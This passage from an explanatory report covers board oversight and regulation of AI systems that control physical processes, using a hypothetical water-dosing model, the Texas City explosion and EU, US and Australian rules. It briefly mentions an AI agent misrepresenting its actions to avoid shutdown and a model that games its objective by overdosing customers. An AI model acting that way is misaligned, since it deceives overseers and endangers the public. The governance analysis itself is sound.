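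### Stopping and restarting

Stop authority is the recognised right and practical ability to take control away from an AI system without asking anyone first. In the previous section's example, the operator needed 25 of the 30 available minutes to correct one bad dose. If the operator must first phone a manager who takes ten minutes to answer, the correction comes after 35 minutes, and unsafe water has already left the site.

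People can hesitate even in an obvious emergency. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After the explosion, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, which helped feed the fire. One of their managers tried to consult the company's office on shore before shutting down, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised the delay.

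Operators will also hesitate if they expect to get in trouble for stopping a system that turns out to be working. Suppose a needless stop costs the water company $3,000 in chemicals and staff time, while an overdose that nothing else prevents would cost $30 million. Stopping is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real overdose is above 3,000 ÷ 30,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. At those odds, nearly all correct decisions to stop would look like mistakes afterwards, so the company should promise in writing not to punish operators for them.

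In practice, stopping the system depends on equipment. The stop control has to work when the network is down, and it can't rely on the AI system to stop itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list an agent misrepresenting its actions to avoid a shutdown as one of the risks. The water company needs one control for each site and another for all 20, and someone should test both regularly.

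Stopping the model is different from stopping the process. If the operator takes the pump off model control, the backup rule continues to dose the water, so the operator should be free to do this on suspicion alone. Stopping the pump or closing the whole site creates other dangers, from acidic or dirty water, so those steps need a procedure that weighs one danger against another. Some machines have no harmless way to stop. A robot arm that loses power may drop its load, and a car that halts in the road can block an ambulance, as Waymo's did in San Francisco. A company that can't say what state its equipment will be in after a stop isn't ready to allow direct control.

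OSHA's process-safety rule also separates stopping from restarting. Employers must assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators and write separate steps for starting up again, because the two decisions need different evidence. An operator can stop the model because a reading looks odd, but restarting it safely requires knowing that the cause, such as a coated sensor, is gone. The person who stops the model should therefore record what they saw. Lion Air's mechanics and its next crew lacked that information because the previous crew had left it out of the log.

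### One name at the top

Rules about who may connect, change and stop the system don't determine who is accountable for it as a whole. In US aviation, a federal regulation called Part 5 requires airlines and some other companies to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over operations and controls the money and staff they need. The executive appoints managers to look for hazards and monitor the safeguards, but keeps ultimate responsibility for the safety of operations.

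The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead divides responsibility between organisations. Each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for ensuring it continues to drive itself safely and legally. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. A person who is in charge generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives proper warning. In June 2025, the government said it expected the full system to be in force from the second half of 2027.

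The aviation model suits a company that controls its own operations, because one person can both request and fund a safeguard. The Act is better suited to technology that the user can't inspect or alter. It also protects people from blame for commands they never approved, which would help an operator who had time to save only one of 20 sites. The water company could use both, with Marsh as accountable executive and a contract that makes the vendor responsible for the model's behaviour within its stated range. The company would still have a duty to supply safe water.

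"AI Trust Is A Board-Level Issue," published in *Corporate Board Member*, argues for a single owner. Its author, who ran complaints departments at several financial companies before joining Amazon, says the most common gap is the lack of a named owner rather than the lack of a policy. The author wants a specific executive to be accountable for any material harm, not "the AI team" or a governance council. The evidence is one person's experience, none of it in heavy industry, but the pilot that slipped into direct control shows how this gap can arise.

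Nobody is an expert in all of water chemistry, control engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so Marsh would have to sign documents that she couldn't check herself. In aviation, the accountable executive needs power over money and staff more than technical knowledge, which specialists provide. This works only if the specialists can refuse, which is why Marsh can't overrule Reeve's refusal. A committee would bring more expertise, but each member could assume that another had checked the difficult part.

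A company can also get this wrong by naming someone too junior, such as Lind, who understands the model but can't hire another operator or delay a launch. He would take the blame for decisions he had no power to change, like the operator in Elish's "moral crumple zone". Even with the right executive named, whoever is in the control room has to be able to decide to stop the system when that executive is away. Marsh works perhaps 1,800 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so she is away for about four hours in every five.

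## What should the board decide, and what should it be told?

The authority table lets Helen Marsh, the operations director, move the dosing model to a less supervised mode only within limits that the board has set. Marsh shouldn't set those limits, because direct control is supposed to relieve the budget she runs. The prospect of savings could also influence the directors, so they should set the limits before anyone brings them a profitable proposal.

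### Decisions that stay with the board

The board's most important decision is which physical harm the company will not accept for any gain. A company that adds a caustic chemical to drinking water can't reduce the chance of harm to zero, so the board has to set a maximum probability for that harm. Managers can weigh cost against safety below that limit, but no saving justifies exceeding it.

The board also sets the level of consequence above which direct control needs its approval. The water company could require approval wherever an AI's worst credible error could cause death or permanent injury, assuming no safeguard works. The dosing model would then need approval. So would the office assistant, because its scheduling account could stop pumps for long enough to let dirty water into the pipes, although removing the account would be simpler. Managers can decide about the heating optimiser.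 The coding assistant and the maintenance model could both cause burns, but neither controls equipment directly, so they would need board approval only if managers wanted to let them act without the engineer or the crew.

About 200 pieces of equipment at the 20 sites could seriously hurt someone, and a board that meets six times a year can't consider each one. It can approve a type of use, such as caustic soda dosing at sites of the same design.

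Directors also name the accountable executive, here Marsh, choose the committee that oversees her work, and set her pay. If her bonus depends on chemical savings, she loses money whenever an operator stops the model.

### How heat maps and expected losses hide rare accidents

Many companies show their boards a heat map, a coloured grid in which each risk's score is its likelihood multiplied by its severity, both often rated from 1 to 5. Suppose the water company gives the lowest likelihood score to anything that happens less than once in 20 years.

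| Risk across the company | Estimated frequency | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong water bills | Several times a year | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Fatal overdose, advisory mode | Once in 500 years | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Fatal overdose, direct control without an extra safeguard | Once in 50 years | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The map ranks wrong bills above a fatal overdose. It also doesn't show a tenfold rise in the chance of an overdose, because the old and new frequencies both fall in the lowest band. A director who compared this year's map with last year's would see no sign that the company had connected a model to its pumps. The severity scale has the same defect, since one death and a poisoning in 20 towns both get the top score.

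Expected loss rises tenfold when the risk does, but it makes the accident look like a modest annual expense. If an overdose costs the company $30 million and has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year in advisory mode, the expected loss is $60,000 a year. Under direct control, where the chance is ten times higher, it is $600,000. If direct control saves $1 million a year, the company appears to gain $460,000 a year by accepting the extra risk.

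The company saves money every year, but the accident probably won't happen during any one director's time on the board. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of an accident over a nine-year term is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent, so the decision will look like a success five times in six. The calculation also treats a customer's death as a cost to the company, using a figure that someone in the finance department chose.

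Heat maps are still useful for sorting dozens of ordinary risks, but the company should take every risk of death or permanent injury off the map and list it separately, with a numerical estimate of its frequency and the safeguards the estimate relies on.

### The injury rate at Texas City

An accurate number can also mislead a board. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed about 8 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Sixteen minutes later, liquid that had escaped through a vent stack formed a cloud and exploded. No AI was involved,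 but the false reading resembles the one from the water company's coated sensor.

The refinery had a very low injury rate, which is the number of recorded injuries for every 100 full-time workers in a year:

injury rate = injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours represent 100 workers at 2,000 hours each. At a site with 2,000 workers, ten injuries give a rate of 0.5. BP counted a death as one injury, so the rate would be the same whether ten people cut their hands or one of the ten died. A release of flammable liquid that hurts nobody doesn't affect the rate. The same stack had produced eight serious releases in earlier years, and the tower had reached high levels in most start-ups. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events.

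BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. Its members included Nancy Leveson, whose work led to STPA. The panel found that BP had become much better at preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, and had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions. Safety measures such as gloves and handrails can reduce injury rates without making a tower less likely to overfill. The water company would learn even less from its injury rate, because the rate covers workers and the people most at risk are customers.

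From 1999 to 2005, BP's management sent a board committee an annual report on health, safety and environmental matters, which discussed process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases). However, BP combined the figures as they moved up the company, so those that reached the head of the refining business no longer showed results for individual refineries. The board relied on what management presented, and the Baker Panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP thought its safety systems worked and how well they actually worked. Audits mostly checked whether the required systems existed, and some found the same faults repeatedly.

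The two investigations reached different conclusions about BP's spending. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's top executives, who had set targets to cut budgets by 25 per cent in 1999 and again in 2005. The Baker Panel lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, but thought the company had not always put enough resources in the right places. A board can cause the same damage unintentionally, for example by approving a cut from two control-room operators to one without asking how quickly one operator can correct a bad dose.

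### What the OECD asks of senior leaders

The OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) draws on Texas City and other disasters. It groups its advice under leadership and culture, risk awareness, information, competence, and action. Its most practical part is a list of questions that leaders have to answer themselves rather than pass to the safety manager. They score each question 1 if they can easily show that the answer is yes, 2 if they are unsure, and 3 if they see a gap.

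The OECD asks whether process safety is on the agenda of every board meeting, whether one named board member is responsible for it, and whether leaders visit plants and work to remove whatever stops bad news from reaching them. It also wants leaders to personally help assess how budget cuts affect safety, and to check that bonuses don't reward production at the expense of safety. It also asks how they would first react if an operator shut down an expensive plant. If a director would first ask what the shutdown cost, that is probably one reason operators hesitate to stop a model.

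The guidance predates AI control, but its questions carry over well. A director who can't say which systems have write access should score a 2. The guidance is less helpful on how to divide the work between chief executives and outside directors, because it addresses both as "senior leaders". British regulators have built on it for the COMAH Competent Authorities' *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool* (2022), which they use to examine leadership at sites with major hazards. Inspectors may therefore ask some companies similar questions.

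### A risk-appetite statement for the water company

BP had a goal of "no accidents, no harm to people". The Baker Panel criticised the company for failing to turn such expectations into measurable criteria. A plant manager can't use "zero harm" to decide whether a safeguard may be out of service for a day. The water company's board could instead adopt this statement:

1. Whatever the saving, the estimated chance that a site sends out water that could kill or permanently injure someone stays below 1 in 10,000 a year, in every mode of control.
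2. The board must approve direct control by any AI system that could cause such harm if every safeguard failed. The approval names the sites and water conditions, and expires after 12 months.
3. No AI system can alter or switch off a safeguard that the estimate relies on.
4. A new version of a model runs at one site for 30 days before it goes to any other.
5. If a site exceeds the limit, or nobody can show that it is within it, the pump returns to its backup rule the same day. Marsh tells the chair of the safety committee within 24 hours.
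6. The company will spend up to $500,000 a year on unnecessary stops, extra chemicals and lost savings to stay within these limits. If that isn't enough, managers ask the board for more money.

The last item matters because managers can't tell how strongly the board means the others until they know what it will pay.

The directors also have to work out the total risk they are accepting, because the limit applies to each site separately. Across 20 sites, it allows about a 2 per cent chance of an accident during a nine-year term. Buying another 20 water works would double that chance without any site exceeding its limit. A limit for each site also does not distinguish 20 separate accidents from one that hits 20 towns on the same day, so the statement restricts how fast a new version can spread.

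The limit's main weakness is that it relies on estimates. A manager who wants direct control can get under the limit by assuming that a trip fails 1 time in 1,000 when nobody has shown that it does better than 1 in 100. An engineer from outside the project should approve each assumption, and the board's regular report should show whether the plant behaves as the calculation predicts.

### A one-page report

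After the Texas City refinery explosion, the Baker Panel told BP to give its board both lagging indicators, which count past harm such as injuries, and leading indicators, which show that a safeguard is weakening while there is still time to repair it. The panel also warned that BP had overloaded its refineries with initiatives, so a board should hesitate to ask for 40 indicators if seven are enough.

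The water company can derive its indicators from its own risk calculation. One unsafe dose per site each year works out to five a quarter across its 20 sites, and the pump limit is expected to miss 1 in 10 of them. The table shows an invented report for one quarter, with all 20 sites under direct control and a separate limiter backing up the pump limit. It has a column for individual sites and shifts because reporting only totals would repeat BP's mistake.

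| Indicator | Expected or limit | Company total | Where it stands out | What it should prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe doses that the model ordered | 5 | 14 | Site 7: 9 | Take Site 7 out of direct control |
| Unsafe doses that got past the pump limit | 1 in 10 | 1 of 14 | Site 7: 1 | Test that pump limit |
| Overrides, when operators took a pump from the model | No target | 22 | None at night | Plant test errors during night shifts |
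| Hours of direct control with a safeguard bypassed | 0 | 26 | Site 12: 26 | Ask who allowed it |
| Changes that went into service without review | 0 | 2 of 9 | Site 7: a new acidity sensor | Check whether the sensor caused the unsafe doses |
| Trip valves overdue for their yearly test | 0 | 3 | Site 15: three years since the last test | Test them now, and ask what caused the delay |
| Drills that reached a safe dose within 30 minutes | At least 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Both failures at night; the slower took 41 minutes | Find out what held up the night shift |

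Nine of the 14 unsafe doses came from Site 7, which had a new sensor that nobody reviewed. The other 19 sites had five between them, almost exactly as expected, so the total alone would wrongly suggest that the model is failing everywhere. A director without any knowledge of machine learning can connect the row on unsafe doses with the row on the sensor.

At Site 12, the trip was out of service for 26 hours while the model kept control. That left only the pump limit and the separate limiter, which each fail 1 time in 10. The expected harm was then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year, so the bypass added:

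0.01 × 26 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 30 per cent of the site's yearly allowance. At Site 15, a valve that sticks once in 50 years has not been tested for three years. The chance that it has stuck is therefore about 3 ÷ 50, or 6 per cent, but the board approved only 1 per cent.

Overrides have no target because a low number is as ambiguous as a high acceptance rate in advisory mode. Both drill failures also happened at night, which suggests that the night shift has stopped watching the model. Marking the drill result green would have ended the discussion, because the result meets its target.

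The number of unreviewed changes is also ambiguous, because the company can count only those it finds. A count of zero is reassuring only if someone compared the software and sensors at every site with the list of approvals.

Small counts also vary by chance. If the true average is five unsafe doses a quarter, the company will see eight or more about once in eight quarters, but 14 or more less than once in 1,000. Directors who demand an inquiry every time the count reaches eight will waste a lot of engineers' time. Bonuses shouldn't depend on any of these figures, because the easiest way to improve most of them is to stop recording events. At Texas City, some staff feared retaliation for reporting problems.

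Colin Reeve, the safety engineer, should send the page directly to the directors, along with any of his refusals that Marsh disputes. Each quarter, an auditor from outside the operations department could pick one row and trace it back to the logs. Directors should hear within a day if the trip acts, because this is expected only about once in five years across the whole company (20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 times a year).

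### How much evidence supports the 2026 advice?

Antukh, who described the missed maintenance alerts in an article for the US directors' association NACD, recommends that boards ask for models of physical consequences, staged deployment and rigorous tests of manual operation. He also wants a single owner for the gap between IT rules and operational technology (OT) safety standards. The advice is sensible, but his main example is an unnamed power station, and he founded a firm that advises boards on AI and cybersecurity.

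Sharma's playbook on the World Economic Forum's website proposes a more original exercise, a "synthetic subpoena" drill, in which management has to defend one high-stakes decision by an AI agent as if a court had demanded an explanation. At the water works, a director could pick a dose at random, say the one at 3:12 a.m. on 14 August at Site 12, and give managers two hours to produce the sensor reading, the model version, the permission and the name of the person who approved the operating range. If the managers can't agree on who keeps the logs, the drill is still useful because it shows that this responsibility is unclear.

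Sharma says a system should not be operating if leaders can't trace its decision to defined objectives and human intent. That is a reasonable minimum, but a dangerous model could meet it. For the model that scored well by giving customers 12.5 times the intended dose for an hour each day, the company could show the objective, who approved it and that the model followed it. Sharma's directive to examine what the system's objective rewards would be more likely to expose that problem. He illustrates it with an invented purchasing agent that bargains so hard it ruins a critical supplier.

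Sharma also wants systems to pause for a person's approval before high-stakes actions. He gives no data and names no company that has run the drill. The World Economic Forum states on its page that the views are his alone. Yet Bochman, of the consultancy West Yost, attributes the playbook to "members of the WEF" in *AI Guardrails #5*, a brief for the boards of water utilities, and says that many consider it the best piece on the subject. Readers who see the advice in both places could easily mistake it for two independent findings. Bochman adds that directors don't need AI skills but do need to hear immediately when something significant happens. Law firms give similar advice. A&O Shearman's *The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) tells boards to concentrate on higher-risk uses and, ideally, to discuss AI regularly.

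The evidence from process safety is better, although it isn't experimental. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents to explain one explosion, and the Baker Panel studied all five of BP's US refineries. Both worked with hindsight. The OECD bases its guidance on the experience of experts from companies and regulators, and cites no comparison showing that boards that follow the guidance have fewer accidents. A board has good reason to copy practices that would have exposed known failures, such as reporting figures for each site, but less reason to trust any particular drill or committee structure.

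### What boards know and what reaches them

Surveys find little AI expertise on boards. Bochman cites a KPMG survey in which nearly three-quarters of boards had only limited expertise. In a McKinsey survey, 66 per cent of directors said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, according to a news report that Currier quotes on a copyright blog. The same report says that only 13 per cent of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI-related expertise. None of these figures covers expertise in industrial control, which the water company's board needs at least as much.

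More boards discuss AI than measure it. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 62 per cent of 146 respondents said their full board had set aside time for AI, but only 23 per cent said it had audited where the company used AI, and 6 per cent (nine people) said it had established metrics for management's reports. Most boards may therefore have no agreed way to notice that the model at Site 7 has changed. The survey is more than a year old and does not separate AI that controls equipment from AI that writes emails.

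The best figures on how often OT risks reach directors are older still. In a study by the Ponemon Institute (2021), which the OT security vendor Dragos distributes, 35 per cent of respondents said that someone responsible for OT cybersecurity reported to the board. Of those, 41 per cent said that this happened only after an incident. The share whose boards heard at other times was therefore:

0.35 × (1 − 0.41) ≈ 21 per cent

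Boards may still regard the risk as serious. In an undated PwC survey, 90 per cent of respondents said their boards saw OT cyber risk as either the highest business risk or a high technology risk. The two surveys had different respondents, but a board can easily rate a risk as high without receiving regular reports on it.

Fortinet's *2026 State of Operational Technology and Cybersecurity Report* (2026) suggests that responsibility may be moving further from the boardroom. The share of respondents who gave ultimate responsibility for OT security to the chief information security officer or chief information officer fell from 69 per cent in 2025 to 60 per cent in 2026. Fortinet, which sells security products, interprets the fall as a sign of maturity, on the grounds that top executives have reduced the risk enough to delegate it. That may be true of some companies, but BP also delegated a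 great deal to its refinery managers, and the Baker Panel criticised it for doing so without defining what it expected of them on process safety. All three surveys are about cybersecurity, so they would miss cases in which a model gives a dangerous dose without any intruder.

### A separate AI committee or the safety committee?

Ammanath's Deloitte memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, suggests either creating a new group for AI or widening an existing committee's remit. Large companies seem to favour existing committees. JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have made a particular committee, such as audit or governance, responsible for AI. In the NACD survey, only 6 per cent of respondents had a dedicated technology committee to oversee AI.

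A separate AI committee has time to learn the subject and can see that the same supplier's model does the hiring, billing and dosing. But having two committees would split up related facts about physical risk. At Site 7, a technician replaced a sensor and the model then ordered unsafe doses. The safety committee would hear about the sensor and the AI committee about the doses, and each might see nothing unusual in its half.

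The water company should therefore have its safety committee oversee every AI system that can trigger physical action, and leave the systems used for billing and hiring to the audit committee. The safety committee will need someone who understands learned models, either as a member or as an adviser the directors choose themselves. A company without a safety committee, such as a bank whose only physical AI runs its buildings, can use its risk committee. According to Ammanath, 72 per cent of boards in a Deloitte survey had at least one committee responsible for risk oversight.

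A committee of BP's board received safety reports for years before the explosion, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that no director was responsible for checking whether the company's programmes for preventing major accidents worked. The agency asked BP to appoint an additional director with expertise in process safety. A director with that expertise would also strengthen the water company's committee.

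### Can part-time directors oversee such systems?

The dosing model sends 28,800 commands a day, and a director might spend ten hours a year on it. In a 2025 survey of more than 200 public-company directors by Corporate Board Member and Diligent, 53 per cent said they didn't often receive real-time data between meetings. Some critics conclude that outside directors can't oversee AI that acts at machine speed.

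Real-time data would not help the board much at the water works, where a director watching the figures on a phone would only get in the operator's way during the 30 minutes available. The job of BP's directors was to find out whether the alarms worked and whether the site had enough trained staff, not to watch the level in the tower. Those facts change over months. Ten hours is enough to read four one-page reports, visit a site and question Reeve without Marsh in the room, but not if AI comes up only occasionally. The 74 per cent of directors in Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* who do not do so fall short of the OECD's standard for process safety.

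The objection is stronger when it concerns knowledge. A director can see that 14 is more than five, but may not know whether five was a sensible number to expect, and the managers who proposed it want the model to have direct control. For this reason, the Baker Panel told BP's board to hire an independent monitor to report to it annually for at least five years. The water company could pay an outside engineer to check the risk calculation before the board votes and again each year. If the directors can't follow the engineer's explanation, they can keep the model in advisory mode, as long as the operators catch enough of its errors to meet the limit.

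## Which rules apply before AI may act on a physical process?

A board's own limits add to what the law requires, which is less than many directors would expect. Neither the EU nor the US federal government requires a water company to get permission before giving an AI model write access to a pump. The company must still follow rules on products, drinking water, workplaces and infrastructure, but lawmakers wrote most of these without AI in mind. The main exception is the EU's AI Act (2024), whose duties for such systems don't start until December 2027.

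### When AI counts as a safety component in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI that affects equipment can be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a lift or a medical device whose safety law requires third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

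Both routes depend on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union changed in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

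A supplier can't avoid the Act just by selling its product as "optimisation". Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which counts as a safety component because its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The dosing model similarly saves chemicals, and its failure could burn customers.

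The dosing model is probably high-risk, but there is still room for doubt. The Act's introductory text describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but that it doesn't need in order to function. Read literally, that would cover a learned trip but not the model that runs the process and makes the trip necessary. However, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, although it is part of how the junction works. Their examples also include two high-risk systems for drinking water, a pressure sensor and a program that predicts sewage overflows, but none for chemical dosing. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge.

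AI that only informs people usually falls outside the category. The Commission gives the example of a system that predicts power cuts and warns the control room. It reasons that the system is one precaution among several and that a false warning would not cause a power cut. This reasoning does not cover missed warnings, such as the one in Antukh's power-station example. Yet the Commission treats a missed detection as a reason for high-risk classification in another example, where AI detects heavy loads on weak bridges.

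The rules leave a wider gap for the water company's office assistant. The Act classifies systems mainly by their maker's intended purpose, which here is to summarise pump reports. The assistant's account can stop pumps at 20 sites, but that access alone doesn't make it high-risk. If the company deliberately gave it a safety task, the company would take on the maker's duties. The original supplier would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but the Omnibus lets a supplier avoid this by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general office software have a strong incentive to include that statement in their terms.

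### Duties of the maker and the operator

The Act calls the maker a "provider" and the organisation using the system a "deployer". If the water company's own AI team builds the dosing model, the company is both.

| Duty | Maker | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and bring it to a safe stop | Assigns people with the training, authority and support to do this |
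| Logging | Makes the system record relevant events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Robustness | States the system's accuracy and protects it against faults and attacks | Monitors it and supplies suitable input data, where it controls the data |
| Danger in use | Corrects the system and reports serious incidents to the authorities | Suspends use and informs the maker and the authorities |

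The maker must also manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, and write technical documentation and instructions. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

The oversight duty doesn't require approval mode. A company can let the model send every dose directly to the pump, as long as people can oversee it effectively and intervene. The Act sets no maximum number of sites per operator and no response time. An inspector could reasonably argue that someone who needs 25 minutes to correct one site can't effectively oversee 20 sites, but the company would have to do that calculation for itself.

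The robustness duty is similarly general. The Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it requires makers of systems that keep learning to guard against biased outputs feeding back into later training. That would apply to a dosing model that learns from its own inflated doses. But the Act sets no failure rate comparable to a safety integrity level, so two makers could both claim to comply while providing very different amounts of protection.

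Under the EU AI Act, the maker of an AI system for the water supply assesses the system itself and declares that it complies. No outside body checks this declaration before the system starts work. The European Union notes that, among the Act's listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently need outside assessment. A company that builds its own dosing model can therefore certify it for 20 towns without an outside review.

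### The new dates and the systems they exempt

Duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the readiness of standards and other support, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

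Companies will therefore have to comply even though most of the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards that makers of high-risk AI need, the one on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. A maker that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Without one, the maker has to decide for itself what "robust" means and defend that decision to the authorities.

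Until December 2027, the Act mainly requires the water company to help its staff learn about AI. The Omnibus also softened this duty, so companies must take measures to help staff learn but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

The Omnibus also confirms that a high-risk system that entered service before its start date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. If the water company connects the dosing model at one site on 1 December 2027, it could connect the same model at the other 19 in 2028 and still be exempt.

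The exemption gives companies an incentive to rush and then to avoid changing the model. If engineers find a weakness in 2029, redesigning the model could make all the duties apply at once, while keeping the weak model would not. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could include some municipal water works.

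### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines from forklifts to factory robots. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, who must assess risks and meet safety requirements before sale. A company that modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan, including through software, takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures.

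Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The regulation requires an outside body to assess a short list of products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. If such a component is built into a machine, the outside body examines only that component. A camera system that stops a robot when it recognises a person could qualify, but a model that plans the robot's route probably would not, because it isn't used to provide safety.

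Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Their software-based safety systems must record data about safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year in case the authorities request it. The regulation also forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the result could be dangerous.

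However, it doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning after sale clearly qualifies, but a manufacturer might argue that a model it trained once and then froze doesn't, because its behaviour no longer evolves. The two are much alike for the person in front of the robot, since nobody fully specified how either would respond.

Before the Omnibus, high-risk AI in machinery would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, so the European Union exempted machinery from direct application of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In principle, manufacturers then won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

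Ståhl and Romani (2026), officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake for pedestrians but fails to recognise a colleague, and which keeps no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The older machinery rules still apply in the meantime, and from January 2027 that brake may well need outside assessment and a record of its safety decisions. But the Machinery Regulation provides for the record only so that authorities can check compliance, so the driver might still never see it.

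Their worry about timing also has some basis. The Commission's requirements can take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of the EU objects within two months, and either can extend that period by another two months. Manufacturers may meanwhile rely on standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Only one of those standards has been published, so manufacturers have little to rely on yet.

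### How US electricity rules reach AI

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Regulators rely on rules for each industry, which can cover an AI system because of what it does. For example, companies that own or run the high-voltage grid must follow reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and approved by a federal commission. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

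If a grid company wants an AI system in its main control centre to switch transmission lines, NERC's cybersecurity standards require it to first determine whether failure or misuse of the equipment would affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. The company may not assume that a backup would prevent the effect. An AI system that can open circuit breakers would almost certainly meet this test, even though the relevant standard doesn't mention AI.

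The company then has to control who can reach the system, log security events and keep a record of the installed software. Before making a change to that software, the company must authorise it and identify the security controls the change could affect. At the most critical control centres, staff must also test the change before it goes live. Certified operators must staff the control room. Separate standards cover the physical result. For the most dangerous overloads, they give the company at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within its limits. Taking longer breaks the rule, whether a person or software chose the switching.

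However, the software tests check whether a change weakens cybersecurity, not whether the model makes good decisions, so a retrained model could pass them all and still switch the wrong line in a heatwave. The 15-minute test also excludes a model that predicts transformer failures weeks ahead. NERC's standards generally don't cover local distribution networks, so AI that controls thousands of home batteries may face only state rules.

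NIST is working on guidance that would cover more industries. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which NIST published on 7 April 2026, sets out a plan for a "profile" that would apply its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure, including operational technology. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names energy, water and transport among the sectors and invites companies to help shape the text. Operators won't have to follow the profile, since NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as practices for them "to consider". NIST is also revising the underlying framework. Its programme page, updated on 30 September 2026, does not mention a draft of the profile.

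### New South Wales and the allocation of work

New South Wales, Australia, amended its workplace safety law in early 2026 to cover "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way such a system allocates work doesn't put workers at risk, for example by overloading them. Union officials who suspect a breach can require the business to help them inspect the system.

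This law binds the business that uses the software and does not rely on a list of high-risk uses. It also covers excessive workload, which the EU and US rules described here barely address. If scheduling software assigned the alarms from all 20 water sites to one operator, that could be a breach. The amendment protects only workers, but the state's older safety law already requires businesses to protect other people, including households that drink the water, from the risks of their work. Neither duty requires an outside check before a system starts, so much depends on inspectors, unions and courts deciding what was reasonably practicable, often after someone has been hurt.

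### The water works under EU and US law

If the water company operated in the EU or the US, these would be the main rules for its dosing model.

| Subject | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| The model's design and testing | AI Act from 2 December 2027, if the model is a safety component | No federal rule |
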